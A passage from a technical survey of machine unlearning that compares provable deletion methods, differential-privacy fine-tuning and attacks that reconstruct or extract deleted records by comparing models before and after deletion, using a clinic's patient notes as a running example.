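The clinic's patients need protection only during fine-tuning, because that is when their notes entered the model. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies differential privacy to a code-completion model only while fine-tuning it on private code. Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, presents a similar workflow for the Gemma models, using the software library behind VaultGemma.

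The VaultGemma report warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, since the base model may have memorised personal details before the private fine-tuning began. The warning is fair for anyone whose data was on the public web, but it applies to the patient only if her notes were there too.

Dimension becomes a problem again when the dataset is small. The clinic has 5,000 patients, so even a batch that includes all of them is about a hundredth the size of VaultGemma's. With the same $z$, fine-tuning all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model would add noise about 11 times as long as the largest clipped gradient. Training an adapter with 0.3 percent as many weights would reduce this to about 0.6 times. Both figures would be higher in practice, because using every patient in every batch requires a larger $z$ for the same guarantee. Training fewer weights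 therefore greatly reduces the noise, but may not reduce it enough.

Koloskova and colleagues also tried DP-SGD, with the group rule, on their small network on top of a frozen public ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100 it never exceeded 20 percent accuracy in 50 passes, even with a weak guarantee of $\varepsilon = 50$, whereas noisy fine-tuning reached 60 percent. The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to DP-SGD, given the low noise levels published for noisy fine-tuning. But the group rule does put DP-SGD at a disadvantage when the forget set is large.

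### Protecting the data before training

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues protect the data instead of the model. They train a base model on a protected copy of the data, so a deletion only requires going back to that base model and fine-tuning it on the original records that are retained.

One version of the method groups at least $k$ similar records in a table and shuffles each column within the group, so an intruder has at most a $1/k$ chance of linking a person to the right record. For photographs, it groups similar images and shuffles each pixel position across the group. The other version adds differentially private noise to the values.

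On CIFAR-10 they deleted a random 5 percent of the training images and allowed each method other than retraining and sharding five passes of fine-tuning:

| Method | Accuracy after deletion (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94.3 | 417 |
| Sharding, 5 shards | 69.2 | 530 |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 45.9 | 24 |
| Shuffled data, $k = 30$ | 85.4 | 24 |
| Noisy data, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 83.2 | 24 |

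With fifty passes, the version with noisy data reached 92.6 percent. It needs to store only two models, the protected base and the everyday one. The protection lowers the everyday model's score even before any deletion, to 83.5 percent from 94.7 percent with ordinary training.

The $\varepsilon$ in the last row applies only to changes of up to 16 pixels, which the noise hides, but a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels. By the group rule, the guarantee for a whole image is no better than $\varepsilon = 64$, which rules out almost nothing. This figure follows from the published settings, but Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues don't report it.

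It is also unclear how much the protected base model contributes. Before fine-tuning, the version with noisy data had an accuracy of 20.5 percent, only about twice that of guessing. The rest of the accuracy came from five passes over the retained images, and five passes from random starting weights might have done nearly as well. Retraining took 100 passes, so it isn't the right comparison for this question.

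The results for tables are more convincing. On income, heart-disease and credit records, small neural networks kept nearly all their accuracy. Clinical notes are harder to protect than tables or small photographs, because free text has no fixed columns to shuffle and a single sentence can identify a patient. The experiments didn't include language models.

### Predicting a retrained model without producing one

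Some people need to know only how a model would behave without certain data, and don't need the retrained model itself. For example, a researcher may only want to know whether it would still name the patient's drug. Gunn proposes a scheme that predicts such outputs from calculations made once, during training.

Give each training example $i$ a number $w_i$, where 0 means the example counts normally and 1 means training ignores it. Let $f(w)$ be the output of interest after training with those numbers, such as the probability of the right drug. Deleting a set of examples means changing their $w_i$ from 0 to 1. For two notes, suppose that

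$$f(w_1, w_2) = a + b_1w_1 + b_2w_2 + c\,w_1w_2.$$

If both notes mention the drug, the model might name it with probability 0.90. Deleting either note alone lowers this only to 0.85, because the other note remains, but deleting both lowers it to 0.02. Then $b_1 = b_2 = -0.05$ and $c = -0.78$. A method that adds the separate influences would predict 0.80 for deleting both and miss most of the drop. Earlier schemes with proofs for deep learning rely on simplifications of this kind, according to Gunn, so more computation can't remove their error.

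Including the interactions takes too much storage if done directly. With $n$ examples there are about $n^2$ terms for pairs, and $n$ can be in the trillions. Gunn's scheme stores random mixtures of the terms instead:

1. Draw a random complex number $\psi_i$ for every example, scaled so that the whole vector has length 1.
2. Train the model with $w_i = z\psi_i$, where $z$ is an unspecified symbol. The program carries every number through training as a polynomial in $z$ and drops powers above $s$.
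3. Save the resulting weights, which are also polynomials. This is one sketch.
4. Repeat with new random numbers to get more sketches.
5. To make a prediction, compute the output of interest from each sketch, which gives a polynomial $q_0 + q_1z + \dots + q_sz^s$, and combine the results.

The coefficient for the separate influences is $q_1 = \sum_j b_j\psi_j$. Multiplying it by the complex conjugate of $\psi_i$ and by $n$ gives $b_i$ on average, because the other terms cancel. The higher coefficients give the interactions in the same way. Nobody has to choose the forget set or the output of interest before training.

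For an error of $\tau$ and a failure probability of $\delta$, training, storage and prediction all grow by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\tau^2}.$$

The constants in the proof are large. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, its settings require about 82,000 sketches, each of which takes more compute than an ordinary training run. Retraining for each request would take less compute until there were tens of thousands of requests. The error bound is $\tau$ times a factor that depends on how sensitive the output is to changes in the data and grows with the size of the forget set.

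The proof also assumes stability, which means the interaction terms shrink fast enough as they involve more examples. Gunn tested this on microgpt, a teaching model with a few thousand weights, after 1,000 training steps on a list of names. The terms shrank faster than the proof requires. With 500 sketches, the scheme predicted what the loss on the name "max" would have been if training had left out the 18 names that contain an "x". Including interactions made the prediction more accurate. Gunn describes the experiments as extremely minimal and leaves open how stability changes with the size of the model and dataset.

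The scheme doesn't make the clinic's model safe to release, because the original weights and the sketches both depend on the patient's notes. Gunn warns that careless use of such predictions can even harm privacy. The scheme would be more useful for evaluation, where the lack of a retrained model to compare against has been a recurring problem. It can be applied to any calculation on the weights, provided the whole calculation is stable. In principle, that calculation could include a round of fine-tuning, and the scheme would then predict how a retrained model would score in a relearning test.

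### The provable routes compared

| Route | Guarantee | What to store | Compute per deletion | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharding | Exact, relative to a retrained set of shard models | Checkpoints for every shard | 3.4% of retraining for one example with 20 shards, nearly all of it for 60 | ImageNet classifiers |
| Replay by Abdullah X | Exact, relative to the logged run without the forget set | Log, early checkpoints, retain set | Nearly all of the logged run for scattered examples | 2.8 billion weights |
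| Separate experts | Exact for one owner's data | One expert per owner | None, if the whole owner leaves | 37 billion weights |
| Adding and subtracting each user's changes | Exact for fine-tuning data | A mask per user, seeds, user data | 20 training steps per user | 1.5 billion weights |
| Newton step | $(\varepsilon, \delta)$, for convex losses | Retain set | 0.4% of training time | Linear classifier |
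| Noisy fine-tuning by Koloskova and colleagues | $(\varepsilon, \delta)$, for any training history | Retain set | 55 to 77% of retraining on a small network | ResNet-18, with a large loss of accuracy |
| Rewinding | $(\varepsilon, \delta)$, for smooth losses | A checkpoint, retain set | Over a third of training in one test | Face classifier |
| DP training, as in *VaultGemma* | $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ per record, weaker for groups | Nothing extra | None | 1 billion weights |
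| Protected data, by Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues | Privacy of deleted records, not closeness to retraining | Protected base model, retain set | 5 passes, 6% of retraining time | ResNet-18 |
| Prediction by Gunn | Outputs of a retrained model, within an error | Hundreds of sketches or more | No training, but every prediction uses every sketch | microgpt |

Every method that has scaled to a billion weights requires the developer to decide before training to keep each owner's data separate, log the run, or add noise from the first step. Methods that can start from a finished model have been much less successful at scale. This fits Gunn's other result, that a certificate valid for every training procedure can gain almost nothing from the trained model.

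### Does difficulty justify a weaker claim?

Some researchers conclude that retraining is the wrong standard for frontier models, an objection that Yoon and colleagues present against their own position. Retraining such a model after every deletion from its pretraining data costs too much, and the developer may no longer have the original pipeline or know exactly where each document came from. A standard that nobody can meet or check is of little use to engineers, who could instead aim for a model that no longer reveals the targeted content in a given set of tests.

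Yoon and colleagues reply that a goal doesn't change because it is hard to reach. If a developer can show only that the model no longer reveals something, it should claim only that. Calling the result unlearning hides which guarantee the user is getting. They don't ask every paper to retrain a frontier model, and they suggest three substitutes for the retrained model:

- For data that entered during fine-tuning, repeat only the fine-tuning stage.
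- Run the full comparison on a smaller model.
- Use the best checkpoint from before the forget set entered training.

The paper should then state what the substitute does and doesn't approximate.

Their reply is persuasive about what developers should claim. The objection also conflates defining a reference with computing it. VaultGemma's guarantee limits how far the released model can be from a copy trained without a particular sequence, even though Google has never trained such a copy.

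Some substitutes are better than others. Repeating the fine-tuning stage gives the clinic an actual retrained model at a cost many organisations can afford. A smaller model may memorise less than the large one and make deletion look easier than it is. An early checkpoint lacks everything the model learned afterwards, so its differences from the unlearned model don't all come from the forget set.

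The objection is strongest for a developer who has to remove a few documents from the pretraining data of a large, ordinarily trained model. None of the routes in the table can currently produce a certificate for that developer with a practical amount of compute. Heuristic methods take much less compute, but some of that saving disappears when the result has to last. UNDO's strongest setting, for example, needs an estimated 80 to 107 percent of the compute for retraining. The developer can suppress the content now, describe that as suppression, and leave the documents out when it next trains a base model from scratch.

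## What does a provable guarantee leave unprotected?

A developer who leaves some documents out of the next training run has unlearned them exactly, but the new model may still reproduce their text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They trained GPT-2-style models with up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch and prompted each one with the first 25 tokens of every training document. Whenever a model completed the next 25 tokens exactly, they deleted that 50-token sequence from the training data. They then trained new models from scratch on the remaining data, and these still completed about 40 percent of the deleted sequences.

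In many cases the remaining data contained a near-duplicate of the sequence or shorter pieces of it. Other sequences, such as counting, are easy for a model to continue even if it has never seen them. When Liu's group also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1 percent. But when they fine-tuned a model on fragments that were too short for the filter to catch, the model learned to complete the whole text word for word.

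The clinic could have a similar problem if a doctor pasted two sentences from the patient's notes into her husband's file. A forget set of her 30 notes would not include that copy. The certificate would still hold, because the reference model also trains on the husband's file. Xu and colleagues add in their survey that copies can survive outside the model, in a search index, a cache or an assistant's saved memory. A certificate for the weights doesn't cover these.

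### Deletion rights and dangerous capabilities

For a deletion right, this is mostly acceptable. The patient asked the clinic to stop using her notes, and her husband has made no such request about his. If she finds out about the pasted sentences, she can ask the clinic to delete those too. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a deletion request under European privacy law may have nothing to do with what the model outputs. Lawyers still disagree about whether that law applies to trained models.

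This gap matters much more when the aim is to remove a capability, because a model retrained without the targeted data may still learn the capability from other data. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a model that never trained on a copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still produce images that resemble him.

Because the bound also limits over-forgetting, a certificate relative to retraining can even work against a safety team. Suppose 90 percent of models retrained without certain virology papers can still explain a dangerous procedure, so 10 percent can't. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the share of unlearned models that can't explain it is at most

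$$e \times 10\% + 0.001\% \approx 27.2\%.$$

At least 72 percent of unlearned models must therefore keep the capability. A method that removed it reliably would violate the certificate.

The guarantee doesn't make relearning from new data any harder than it is for a retrained model, which can relearn quite easily. After image generators had unlearned one class of images, *UNO* (2025) trained them on 20 examples of that class for 50 steps. On handwritten digits, the retrained model went back to producing the removed class more often than any of the heuristically unlearned models did. On photographs of faces, the result was reversed. Each result comes from a single run with 128 generated images per measurement. A safety team may want a model that is harder to teach the removed material than a retrained one, but the retraining standard doesn't require that.

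### Comparing the models before and after deletion

The guarantee covers the output published after a deletion by itself, not in combination with what was published before. Suppose three patients have bills of \$400, \$250 and \$350, and the clinic publishes the exact total, \$1,000. The patient with the \$250 bill withdraws, and the clinic publishes the new total, \$750. That is exactly what it would have published if she had never been a patient, but anyone who saw both totals can subtract them to learn her bill.

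Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, showed that the same subtraction works on linear regression, even after full retraining. Let $x$ be the features of the deleted record and $y$ its target. Let $\beta^+$ be the weights before deletion and $\beta^-$ the weights after retraining. If $X$ holds the features of all the original records and $b$ is $X^\top$ times their targets, the two solutions satisfy

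$$C\beta^+ = b, \qquad (C - xx^\top)\beta^- = b - yx, \qquad C = X^\top X + \lambda I.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$C(\beta^+ - \beta^-) = (y - x \cdot \beta^-)\,x.$$

The bracket on the right is a single number, so the left side is a multiple of the deleted record. Regression models usually include a constant feature equal to 1, which fixes the scale. If the features are age and the constant, and the left side is $(140, 2)$, dividing by 2 gives $(70, 1)$, so the patient was 70. The attacker doesn't have $C$ but can estimate it from public records of similar people.

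The reconstructions were nearly perfect for linear regression. Bertran and colleagues extended the attack to simple image classifiers and recovered recognisable versions of the deleted pictures. Without any deletion, a standard membership attack on a regression model for income did little better than guessing, so most of the risk came from the deletion. If 30 records are deleted at once, the right side of the same equation becomes a sum of 30 such terms, so the attacker recovers only a mixture of the records.

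### Extracting text after exact unlearning

Language models are too complicated for this formula, but an attacker can compare their predictions before and after unlearning instead. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B on several datasets. For exact unlearning, they went back to the pretrained model and fine-tuned it again without a random 10 percent of the data. Their attacker has the opening of each deleted passage, usually the first half, and tries to produce the rest. The attack doesn't require either model's weights. Someone who queried the original model and saved its token probabilities could repeat the queries on the new one.

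Let $p_0(v)$ be the probability that the original model gives to token $v$, and $p_r(v)$ the probability under the retrained model. The attack chooses the token with the highest score $s(v)$, where

$$\log s(v) = \log p_r(v) + w\,\big(\log p_0(v) - \log p_r(v)\big).$$

The idea is that some training on the deleted data would turn the retrained model into the original. A value of $w$ above 1 goes further in that direction. Wu, Pang and colleagues set $w$ to 2 for Phi and 1.4 for Llama, and ignored tokens to which the original model assigned extremely low probability.

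With $w = 2$, the score is $p_0^2/p_r$. Suppose the correct drug is metformin, but the original model gives insulin a probability of 40 percent and metformin 30 percent, so its top prediction is wrong. The retrained model gives insulin 50 percent and metformin 10 percent. The scores are then 0.32 for insulin and 0.9 for metformin, so the attack selects the correct drug.

These are the shares of deleted passages that the attacker completed exactly, in percent:

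| Data | Model | Retrained model alone | Original model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (MUSE) | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| News (MUSE) | Llama-2-7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| Invented authors (TOFU) | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Invented authors (TOFU) | Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Biology papers (WMDP) | Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Biology papers (WMDP) | Llama-2-7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

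The guarantee applies only to the retrained model, and it works well there. Whatever an attacker can learn from the original model alone is already exposed. The additional harm from the deletion is the difference between the last two columns, which ranges from 2.5 to 12.3 percentage points.

Wu, Pang and colleagues also tried the attack on 1,000 synthetic medical notes, assuming the attacker knew details such as a patient's name, date of birth and visit date. The attacker could extract none of the deleted notes exactly from the retrained model alone, 14 percent from the original model alone and 21 percent by using both.

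Deleting more passages at once hardly affected the results, so the mixing that protects records in linear regression doesn't seem to help here. One defence, adding up to ten times as much unrelated text as had been deleted, lowered extraction only slightly. Another, adding noise to the training updates, lowered it to about the level of the original model alone, but left the model barely better on the retained data than before fine-tuning.

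An attacker who has both sets of weights doesn't need the opening words. The attack in *TRACE* (2026) finds tokens whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them in the model) differ between the two models, then assembles them into sentences that are fluent under the original model and much less likely under the new one. In a test on news text, it recovered 51 percent of the deleted samples exactly after NPO and 5 percent after full retraining. Retraining presumably changes the embeddings of nearly all the tokens in the data, so the differences reveal less about which ones appeared in the deleted text. Exact unlearning is therefore much safer than NPO against this attack, but not completely safe.

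Chourasia and Shah exclude before-and-after comparisons from their threat model because, they argue, the right to be forgotten doesn't cover information published before the request. That is a reasonable limit on what the clinic owes the patient, since it can't recall copies that other people have saved, but the comparison is still just as harmful to her.

Training the original model with differential privacy would protect her, as Bertran and colleagues note. A model retrained from scratch doesn't depend on her record, so publishing both models reveals no more about the record than the original's $\varepsilon$ allows. This assumes that her decision to withdraw didn't depend on what the original model revealed.

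### When requests depend on the published model

People often ask for deletion because of something a model has revealed. Chourasia and Shah show that in such cases a deleted record can leak to someone who sees only the model published after the deletion.

In their example, the data are numbers from the set $\{-2, -1, 1, 2\}$, and the "model" is their sum. The dataset is either $\{-2, -1, 2\}$ or $\{-2, 1, 2\}$, and the secret is whether the middle record is $-1$ or $1$. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does.

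| Dataset | Published sum | Deleted records | Sum after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{-2, -1, 2\}$ | $-1$ | $-2$ and $-1$ | $2$ |
| $\{-2, 1, 2\}$ | $1$ | $1$ and $2$ | $-2$ |

The middle record has been deleted in both cases, and the retraining is perfect. But an observer who knows how people react can tell from the final sum which record it was, even without seeing the first sum or the requests. The deleted record influenced who else left, so the retain set carries information about it.

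The same thing could happen with real models. If researchers show that a published model reveals one member of a minority group, other members may withdraw their data too. The group is then underrepresented in the next model, and this underrepresentation reveals that the person belonged to it.

Ginart's definition formally avoids the problem by requiring the forget set to be independent of the model. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* offers a definition meant to cover requests that depend on earlier releases, but Chourasia and Shah prove that a method can satisfy this definition with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$ and still leak. An attacker who designs the pattern of requests can identify a record deleted at step $i$, for $i > 3$, with probability at least $1 - (1/2)^{i-3}$ from a single later release. For a record deleted at step 10, the probability is more than 99 percent.

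Their repair, besides the ban on hidden state, changes the reference. Let $M_i$ be the model published after deletion step $i$, and let $D'$ be the original dataset with the deleted record replaced before any training. For every rule by which people might make requests, there must be a random procedure $\pi_i$ such that

$$R_q\big(M_i \,\|\, \pi_i(D')\big) \le \varepsilon, \qquad R_q(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{q-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P(\theta)}{Q(\theta)}\right)^q\right].$$

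$R_q$ is the Rényi divergence, another measure of how easy two distributions are to tell apart, and $q > 1$ is a fixed parameter. The procedure $\pi_i$ never receives the deleted record or any request that the record influenced. The sums fail this test because the two datasets are identical once someone replaces the middle record. $\pi_i$ therefore has the same output distribution for both, and that distribution can't be close both to one that always gives $2$ and to one that always gives $-2$.

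A method can pass if it also protects the records that remain. Suppose it meets the bound with $\varepsilon_{dd}$ when the requests are fixed in advance, and is differentially private for the remaining records with $\varepsilon_{dp}$, both measured by Rényi divergence. If the requests depend on up to $p$ earlier releases, the bound becomes

$$\varepsilon_{dd} + p\,\varepsilon_{dp}.$$

With $\varepsilon_{dd} = 0.1$, $\varepsilon_{dp} = 0.5$ and four earlier releases, the bound is $0.1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 2.1$. Chourasia and Shah also prove a converse. If tests can reliably detect individual records in the published models, no method can give a strong guarantee against adaptive requests, so protecting people who delete their data depends on also protecting those whose data remains.

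The paper's own method is gradient descent with noise added at every step, both in the original training and after each deletion. For convex losses, the number of steps needed after a deletion is $4\kappa\log(\varepsilon_{dp}/\varepsilon_{dd})$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. With $\kappa = 10$ and the values above, 65 steps are enough for the deletion guarantee regardless of how many records are deleted at once, though keeping the model accurate may take more.

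*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this definition is too weak in one respect and too strict in another. It is too weak because it applies to each release separately. Suppose the clinic holds a patient's record, 0110, and first publishes a random string, 1011. When she withdraws, it publishes 1101, the same string with the digit flipped wherever her record has a 1. Each string by itself is completely random, but comparing the two reveals the record. This attack does need the release from before the deletion, which Chourasia and Shah deliberately leave out.

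The definition is so strict that it rules out even exact totals and bulletin boards where people post messages and later remove them. On such a board, someone may read Alice's message and then ask to delete Bob's message if hers mentions Bob, or Charlie's if it doesn't. A reference that never had Alice's message can't reproduce a choice that depends on it.

### How deletion can expose the people who stay

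Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who never asked for their data to be deleted. Suppose five patients stayed in hospital for 3, 5, 8, 9 and 12 days, and the clinic publishes the median, 8. The patient who stayed 12 days then withdraws. If the clinic uses the lower of the two middle values that remain, the new median is 5, so the deletion has revealed another patient's exact length of stay. In the published version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Carlini and others, *The privacy onion effect*, with first observing that one person's deletion can harm someone else.

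A similar leak occurs in k-means clustering, which assigns each data point to the nearest of several cluster centres, each the average of the points in its cluster. An attacker who has contributed some of the points deletes one of them, which shifts a centre slightly and can make someone else's point switch clusters. If a cluster of five points averaging 10 becomes a cluster of four averaging 9, the attacker can calculate that the point that left was $5 \times 10 - 4 \times 9 = 14$. In simulations with two clusters on a line, Cohen and colleagues found that an attacker could learn several other people's points exactly.

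One could object that exact medians and averages are poor choices for private data anyway. Cohen and colleagues answer with a statistic that is safe to publish once, with a little noise, but not after repeated deletions. It counts how many values occur in the data a number of times that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. Suppose there are four patients, numbered 1 to 4, and the secret is that patients 2 and 3 have a certain diagnosis. The data contain one entry for each of them, plus 12 copies of every number that the attacker has planted. The numbers therefore occur 12, 13, 13 and 12 times, with remainders 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the statistic is 0. To find out about patient 2, the attacker proceeds as follows:

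1. Delete two planted copies of the number 2, which leaves 11 occurrences. The remainder is now 2.
2. Read the new statistic. It has risen to 1, so patient 2 has the diagnosis. For patient 1, the same deletions would leave 10 occurrences with remainder 1, and the statistic would stay at 0.
3. Delete one more copy of the number 2, so that the planted copies are again a multiple of three, and go on to the next patient.

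If the clinic adds noise to each release, the attacker can ask about many overlapping groups of patients and combine the answers. With $n$ possible patients, the attacker can reconstruct nearly the whole secret unless the error is on the order of $\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 patients, that means an error of about 100, whereas a single private release needs an error of only about $1/\varepsilon$.

This version needs $3n^2$ planted records, which is unrealistic. In the main theorem, the statistic answers a large batch of questions at once, and the number of planted records determines which batch. Deleting a few of them switches the statistic to the next batch. The attacker then needs very few planted records, and that number can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset. Each release alone can still be differentially private, although with a larger $\delta$ than usual. With an ordinary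 $\delta$, the attacker needs somewhat more records.

The theorem covers every definition that perfect retraining satisfies, including those from Ginart's, Guo's and Sekhari's groups. But the statistic is artificial, and nobody has shown such a reconstruction for a language model. The attacker also must see a new release after each small group of deletions, so publishing less often should help. Chourasia and Shah note that the law typically gives organisations about a month to comply with a request. A clinic that collects requests and releases one new model a month gives an attacker 12 releases a year, however many deletions there are.

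### A definition for the people who stay

Cohen and colleagues propose a separate requirement. Let $A(D)$ be the first release and $A(D, y_1, \dots, y_i)$ the release after the deletion of records $y_1$ to $y_i$. The method is $k$-undeleted-safe if there is a simulator, $\text{Sim}$, such that for every dataset and every sequence of $j \le k$ deletions,

$$\text{Sim}\big(A(D), y_1, \dots, y_j\big) \approx \big(A(D),\, A(D, y_1),\, \dots,\, A(D, y_1, \dots, y_j)\big).$$

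The simulator receives only the first release and the deleted records. If it can reproduce all the later releases from these, the later releases reveal nothing more about the people whose records remain. The sign $\approx$ can stand for any standard notion of closeness, including the one with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Stricter versions let the attacker choose deletions as the releases come in, and the published paper suggests one in which the attacker starts observing only after some deletions.

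Exact totals pass the test. In the example with the bills, the simulator receives the first total, \$1,000, and the deleted bill, \$250, and outputs the difference, \$750. Anyone with those two numbers could have done the same subtraction, so the other two patients' bills are no more exposed than before. The median fails because a simulator that receives only 8 and 12 cannot work out 5.

The clinic can protect the remaining patients further by adding noise to the first total. If it publishes \$1,010 and later subtracts the \$250 bill, the new total is \$760, which is still off by \$10. The error doesn't grow with further deletions, because the clinic never draws new noise. The same approach works for any result the clinic can compute from a small set of totals. Neural networks aren't trained from such totals, and the paper gives no undeleted-safe method for them.

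The definition deliberately excludes people who withdraw, and the \$250 bill is as exposed as before. A clinic could also satisfy it by publishing one result and then ignoring every deletion request, so the definition can only supplement an unlearning guarantee.
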